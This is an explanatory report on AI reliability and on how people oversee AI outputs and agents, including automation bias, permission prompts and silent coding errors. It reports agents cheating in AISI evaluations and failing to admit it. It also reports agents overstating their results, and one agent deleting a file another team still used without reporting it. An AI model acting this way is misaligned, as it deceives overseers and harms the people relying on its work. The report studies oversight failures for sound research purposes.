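The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot makes its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In their usual chat format, the trained versions were almost 5 percentage points more accurate on average, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 15.8 points.

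The researchers then showed the trained models a question with a proposed answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average depending on how the researchers asked. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" about its last reply is therefore likely to get an overconfident answer. Presenting the reply as the user's suggestion brought the models' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The models in this study were fairly small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

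Most users never see a probability that an answer is right and have to judge it by its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the wording of answers from five open-weight models. They asked 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out who or what it was about. For example, they asked which tribe Geronimo led, and in the incomplete version asked only, "Of which tribe was this chief?"

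The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. When they answered, their error rate was 39.1% for complete questions and 52.0% for incomplete ones. Each question had a complete and an incomplete version, so the difference can't be because the incomplete questions were about harder facts. In 97 cases a model answered the complete version correctly and the incomplete one wrongly, and the reverse happened in only 20.

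The wording of an answer was a poor guide to whether it was wrong. About three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is a reason to check an answer, but the lack of one doesn't make it reliable. Sadi and colleagues measured how well wording separates right from wrong answers on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.56. They were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, though many companies give their chatbots similar instructions.

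Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed. In the refund example, a customer with two recent orders might write, "My parcel came late." If the model picks one order and drafts a reply about it, the employee who reads the draft has no reason to suspect that the customer may have meant the other order.

### Cues that mislead readers

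Good style is almost no help in judging whether a language model has a rare fact right. The model has learned grammar from countless examples but a particular date from one or none, so it writes just as smoothly around an invented date as a real one. Readers can miss the error because they often judge a text by its style, which can work for human writing, since someone who knows little about a subject may write vaguely about it. Precision is no better a guide, as Kalai and colleagues observe that a bluffing model tends to write "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

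A model can generate a reference in the same way as any other text, even though a citation looks like evidence that somebody has checked the claim. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites studies in which models invented court cases and financial data. A reference is useful only if the reader opens it and confirms that it exists and supports the claim, which takes much longer than noticing the citation.

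People also tend to trust an answer that agrees with them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken premise despite having learned the correct information. If a manager asks the model to confirm that a certain courier caused last week's delays, a "yes" may reflect her question more than the delivery records. Models do not always favour what a user says, though. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, they were more doubtful of answers that came from the user.

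The length of an answer can also mislead users. Sadi and colleagues asked the models 50 medical questions with and without a sentence about who was asking. Answers were about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher than when the user was anonymous. The questions themselves didn't change, so a longer answer doesn't mean that the model had more relevant knowledge.

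Sadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which users relied on whatever confidence a model expressed. Most wrong answers in their own study expressed no uncertainty, so such users would have trusted many of them.

### Error rates in 2026

Error rates depend heavily on the task and on how often a model declines to answer. The table shows results for four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, calculated from scores that Kalai and colleagues published. The last column excludes questions that a model declined to answer.

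| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, mainly because it answered fewer questions. The answers it did give were wrong almost as often as GPT-5's, so users had little more reason to believe them. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as the years in which a Mexican general was vice president, and models make fewer mistakes on common facts. All four models now have successors.

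Published "hallucination rates" need careful reading. The blog Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. These can't be shares of all questions, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57% correctly. If the rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

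Models from the same companies rank differently on other tasks. Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 500 questions about everyday choices like the car wash, each with a tempting wrong option. Gemini chose the wrong option in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%. A GPT model helped write the questions, which may have affected GPT's result. Hu, Zhang and colleagues cite a medical study in which leading models hallucinated in 23.4% of reasoning tasks and expressed high confidence even when they did.

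A company can't infer its own system's error rate from these figures. A refund agent that looks up delivery dates in a database doesn't have to remember them, but it may still apply the wrong refund rule. To find out how often that happens, the retailer would have to check a sample of its own cases.

### Agents' reports of their own work

A chatbot's user can at least see the wrong answer, but when an agent has worked for hours, its supervisor may see only a summary, which can be wrong about what the agent did. This can cause a silent error, a mistake that no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents working on hard tasks sometimes did an easier version and overstated what they had achieved.

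The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a related problem in its tests of hacking skills, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. For example, agents searched the internet for solutions or attacked the system running the test. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs each. AISI used another AI model to detect the attempts and treats its results as minimums because that model may have missed some.

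AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model reported the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

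Some AI models cheat much more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost 80 times that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

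Google's models differ so much that a developer's name is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. A retailer could therefore choose a different model so that its employees receive fewer misleading reports. It would probably see different percentages in its own work, because these come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to test for cheating.

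Faisal describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A supervisor who checked only whether free space had increased would have counted the task as a success.

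## Why do people who check automated work overlook its errors?

A reviewer may know enough to spot a mistake and still approve it. Bainbridge (1983), the psychologist who called monitoring an automatic system "an impossible task", also explained why this happens to industrial plant operators and pilots. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the system fails.

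Bainbridge argued that automation makes the work left to human operators harder. Operators with little to do stop paying attention. Because they no longer run the process, they lose track of its state and get out of practice. Yet taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

### Fading attention

Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments from around 1950. In the best known, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported the occasional double step. She concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write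 down numbers without noticing what they are.

Like Mackworth's volunteers, an employee who approves refunds is looking for something rare, though she has more to do. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

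### Why rare errors make objecting seem pointless

Suppose the refund agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, and an employee checks 1,000 refunds. She objects to 80% of the wrong refunds and 10% of the correct ones. That means she objects to 8 of the 10 wrong refunds and 99 of the 990 correct ones. Only 8 of her 107 objections, or about 7.5%, are right.

If *p* is the share of items that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of objections that are right is

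*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more errors would hardly raise the share of the employee's objections that are right. Even if she caught all ten, the share would be only 9.2%. To be right half the time with a catch rate of 80%, she would have to cut her false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8%. The more reliable the agent is, the less likely her objections are to be right. If it got one refund in ten wrong, 47% of them would be right, but if it got one in 1,000 wrong, fewer than 1% would be.

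For every error the employee stops, she holds up about 12 customers who were owed their money. If her refusals were final, she would let two wrong refunds through and block 99 correct ones, for a total of 101 mistakes. Without her, the retailer would make ten. An employee who approved every refund without looking would also make ten mistakes and be right 99% of the time.

Her objections can still be useful if somebody checks them. At two minutes per objection, this takes about 27 minutes for every error she stops. That is a good use of time if the error would have deleted a database, but not if it would have cost the retailer a five-dollar voucher.

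Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before anyone tested it independently. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily tell how such a program performs overall.

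### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that researchers documented it in aviation long before today's AI, and that its causes can be technical, psychological or social. The paper also notes that the bias is hard to prove in real cases, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in an experiment.

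In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS score, supposedly from a new AI system. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct score.

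| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. Some of the gap between these cases and those with correct suggestions reflects the loss of correct advice rather than the effect of wrong advice. Sánchez points out that the suggestions did not come from a real AI system, that they were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it does not measure how often this happens in normal work.

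*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without the prompts, but only 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. If the effect holds more widely, a supervisor who relies on an agent to mark its doubtful refunds may check the unmarked ones less carefully than if the agent marked none.

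People may be just as easily misled by other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Advice from language models has misled doctors too, even doctors with training in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower. The training didn't prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because every doctor had taken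 the course.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 doctors who had AI training, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. This suggests that the doctors without cues already had the knowledge to do better.

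Practice with a poor system may not make people more sceptical of it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, describes its writers' experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations even after an explanation of how it worked. People often get worse feedback at work than in an experiment. For example, an employee who approves a wrong refund may never find out unless the retailer audits the payments.

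### Seeing the suggestion first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. An employee who reads "refund 84 dollars" before she reads the complaint may ask whether 84 dollars is reasonable, when she would have arrived at 30 on her own. Unlike automation bias, which involves trust in the source, anchoring can occur even when she has no particular trust in it.

One precaution is to have people form their own view before seeing the system's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a GPT-4 system's analysis of written medical cases either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the system then summarized where the two analyses agreed and disagreed.

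Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% overall, and those who saw it after giving their own answers scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did better by 8.9 percentage points. In the second group, scores for these decisions rose in 36% of cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. The AI scored about 90% on its own, so staying close to its answer usually helped. Anchoring does harm when the answer a person sees first is worse than the one they would have reached without it.

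The doctor's answer also appeared to influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who includes her own diagnosis when asking an AI system for a second opinion should therefore not treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

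### Losing track of what the system is doing

Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work out where the process was heading and what that meant for their next decisions. An operator who has only been monitoring an automatic system lacks this understanding when an alarm sounds and she has to step in. If she has to act quickly, she must do so with very little information.

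An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve slowly sticks, the controller may keep adjusting other settings to keep the output normal. By the time the operator sees a change, the fault may be beyond control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason.

Researchers call a person's grasp of what is happening around her "situation awareness". Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents weaken it by turning the user from a participant into a recipient of information. For example, an agent may decide early in a run that a certain courier's tracking data is unreliable. Three hours later, an employee gets a permission prompt for one refund. The prompt looks reasonable, and she has no reason to question an assumption she never saw the agent make.

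### Losing skill

People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge argued that they gain a working understanding of a process only by controlling it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those operators' skills. The most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

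The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. Budzyń et al. (2025) studied 1,443 of these unassisted examinations, done by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before the change and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

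The study didn't assign doctors at random to work with AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt and searched the screen less actively, a habit they might soon reverse.

According to The Hospitalist, detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, and the researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

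Follow-up research has not settled the question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial from Norway, tracks how often doctors find at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the studies inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

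Newcomers may be at greater risk than experts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the judgement they need to supervise it. The colonoscopy study can't test this because all its doctors had trained without AI.

### Rejecting good advice

People who supervise AI sometimes trust it too little. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of the European Commission experiment on hiring and lending that the EDPS cites. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men and Germans.

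The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They told those who received AI recommendations whether their version of the AI could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version of the AI, they no longer favoured women, but with the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. The biased system therefore affected the result even though the professionals supervising it were experienced and had been warned.

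However, the professionals didn't follow either version closely. A companion paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed by two points. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, and say they did not observe automation bias.

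People who often disagree with an AI system are therefore not necessarily checking it carefully. The professionals overrode the fair version partly to suit their own preferences, such as Germans' preference for German applicants. In interviews, some said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### How often officials overrule algorithms

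Outside experiments, officials often accept what an algorithm recommends. Police in Durham, England, deployed a tool called HART in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating, according to the EDPS. In Spain, as noted earlier, police departed from VioGén's risk assessment in about 5% of cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that job centre advisers changed the algorithm's result in fewer than one case in 100.

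Some Polish managers discouraged overrides, so the advisers may have noticed errors and left them alone. Whatever the reason, a low override rate limits how many errors officials can have corrected. If the Polish algorithm put 10% of jobseekers into the wrong group, advisers who changed fewer than 1% of its results left more than 90% of those errors in place.

### When people and AI do better together

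There is strong evidence that AI can help people in some medical work. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two radiologists reading each mammogram. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and the rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse.

Language models have helped doctors less with diagnosis. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Sánchez suggests that AI helps less with diagnosis than with reading images because its output is harder to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on an image in seconds, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has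 tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a refund prompt that shows the promised and actual delivery dates should be easier to check than one that only states an amount.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

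In one of the experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people in the second experiment had the same problem as the refund employee with many false alarms, because they couldn't tell well enough when to overrule the AI.

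These experiments mostly used AI systems from before mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the less favourable result probably now applies more often. But a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents one disastrous payment.

People can also help when they have information that the system lacks or has processed wrongly. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of possible child neglect or abuse, and hotline staff decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

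## How well do people supervise AI agents in practice?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could check a risk score against what a caller had told them. Someone supervising an AI agent may see only a line of code in a permission prompt and have dozens more prompts to review.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how people handle permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they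 were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, in which an AI model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so adding the testers as a second safeguard would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

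Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers who saw it early and testers who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing was random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. But the decline fits older research on fading attention.

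Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most subscribers. The study also didn't test how people behave when they have something to lose. The testers weren't working on their own code, and anyone who assumed that nothing in the test environment mattered had little reason to refuse anything. A developer whose customer records are at risk may read more carefully. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so ordinary users could do even worse.

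The published results also leave out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

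Evidence from real work supports the experiment's finding, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users weren't assigned to either group at random, so part of the gap may reflect different kinds of work.

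People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who received a prompt for every action refused 142 of the 238 prompts for those seven actions, or about 60%.

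Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers had to catch a single rare command without knowing to look for it. Yan's participants had also just judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. A programmer's day is probably more like Anthropic's experiment, with many technical prompts and very few dangerous ones. Someone whose agent asks three questions while booking a trip may supervise it better than a programmer would.

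### What approval rates can't show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, and its experiment supports that, but the approval rate alone doesn't. Suppose one prompt in 100 is dangerous. A developer who refuses the dangerous prompt and two harmless ones in every 100 approves 97%. One who refuses three in 100 at random also approves 97%, but stops only 3% of the dangerous prompts. To tell these developers apart, someone has to know which prompts were dangerous, and one way to know is to plant a dangerous command.

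Users reject plans far more often than prompts, about 39% of the time. Anthropic suggests that they scrutinise plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involves 16 decisions and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, she will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans, even if she examines each decision no more closely than a prompt. She may also reject a sound plan because she prefers another design. The 39% figure therefore shows that people still object, but not that plan approval catches more errors.

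Many commands run without a person checking them first, because users have given standing permission for them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for programming languages such as Python. The language rules allow almost as much, because a Python script can delete files just as a direct command can. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

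Experienced users give AI agents more autonomy. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from being a gate to being a switch. More interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users are better at catching errors, since they may also give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often.

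It can be reasonable for users to stop reviewing permission prompts that are badly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking set-up script also approves whatever code it contains. Because the paper analyses only reports of failures, it can't show how often automatic approval saves time without causing harm.

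For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people decide whether to allow an action based on its risk and scope, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. Most were comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, but not with letting them use sensitive data, take destructive actions or go beyond the task. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same request may just be tired, so software shouldn't treat those approvals as a lasting preference or as permission for the future.

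People can also set standing rules deliberately, before they are tired. In one version of Yan's experiment, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. This group stopped about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions, compared with about 60% for those who were prompted for everything. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-bounds actions that went ahead.

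### Errors that pass the tests

A permission prompt draws attention to a particular action, but when an agent hands over finished work, the supervisor has to decide what to examine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people who knew at least the basics of Python programming complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent error, which the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

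The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which results were available. After each task, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they missed the error. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error than when they had missed it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference is probably the time it took to repair the code, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have helped those who missed it. Those who fixed the error also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. Dissanayake and colleagues think they may have been reading or reasoning. If so, supervisors can look inactive while doing their most useful work.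 Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would miss an error.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but many of their extra checks couldn't have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily show this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

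Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in finding and fixing errors in an agent's code. In 23 cases, people ran only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and missed the error. In 40 cases, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the error. People didn't recognise what the evidence meant in 5 of those cases. They did in the other 30, and fixed the code in 26. The remaining two successes came from a general check and from reading the code directly.

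Dissanayake and colleagues describe this gap by distinguishing three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading code, running tests and asking questions. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the error. An employer that counts test runs or minutes on a review screen measures behavioural oversight, and one that asks reviewers how confident they feel measures perceived oversight. In this experiment, both were common when people failed to find or fix the error.

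People's sense of their own effort was still somewhat informative. Sixteen participants fixed one of their silent errors and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were much less useful for comparing one person with another. Participants who knew Python better were also more likely to succeed, but those with more experience of AI agents were not.

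Feedback seemed to help. Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent errors before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of the checks produced evidence of the error, and they interpreted that evidence better. Average confidence hardly changed. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions", so part of the gain may come from knowing that the experiment contained hidden errors.

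A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with failed tests. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as a suggestion that needs a larger study. If a larger study confirms it, people supervising a refund agent would check its work more closely after an obvious mistake, then go back to trusting it after a few correct refunds.

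The 39% figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, since participants fixed 8% of them in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The tasks were also short and had no consequences. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that higher stakes would have led to more checking.

### How developers supervise agents at work

Interviews show how people say they supervise agents when the consequences are real. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

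The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent, argued with it about the design, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" to stay involved, because an agent left alone would make a technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later. Some developers, though, kept the default settings.

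Few developers watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect they didn't need to, because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Agents now work for much longer, so leaving them unwatched may have become riskier. Some developers noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long, but they found it hard to correct an agent midway. They usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

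The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They reviewed more carefully when the consequences were greater, as Salerno and colleagues also found. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know what it did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Each correction made reviewing more laborious, because the agent might change other parts of the code and the developer would have to read all of it again.

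To save time, many developers judged the agent's work by its plan. If the plan looked right, they assumed the agent had followed it. One said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does." This works only if the agent keeps to the plan. AISI's tests show that it may not, because agents in those tests broke explicit rules to reach a goal.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That is true if the tests cover everything that matters, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the silent errors were the ones the tests didn't cover.

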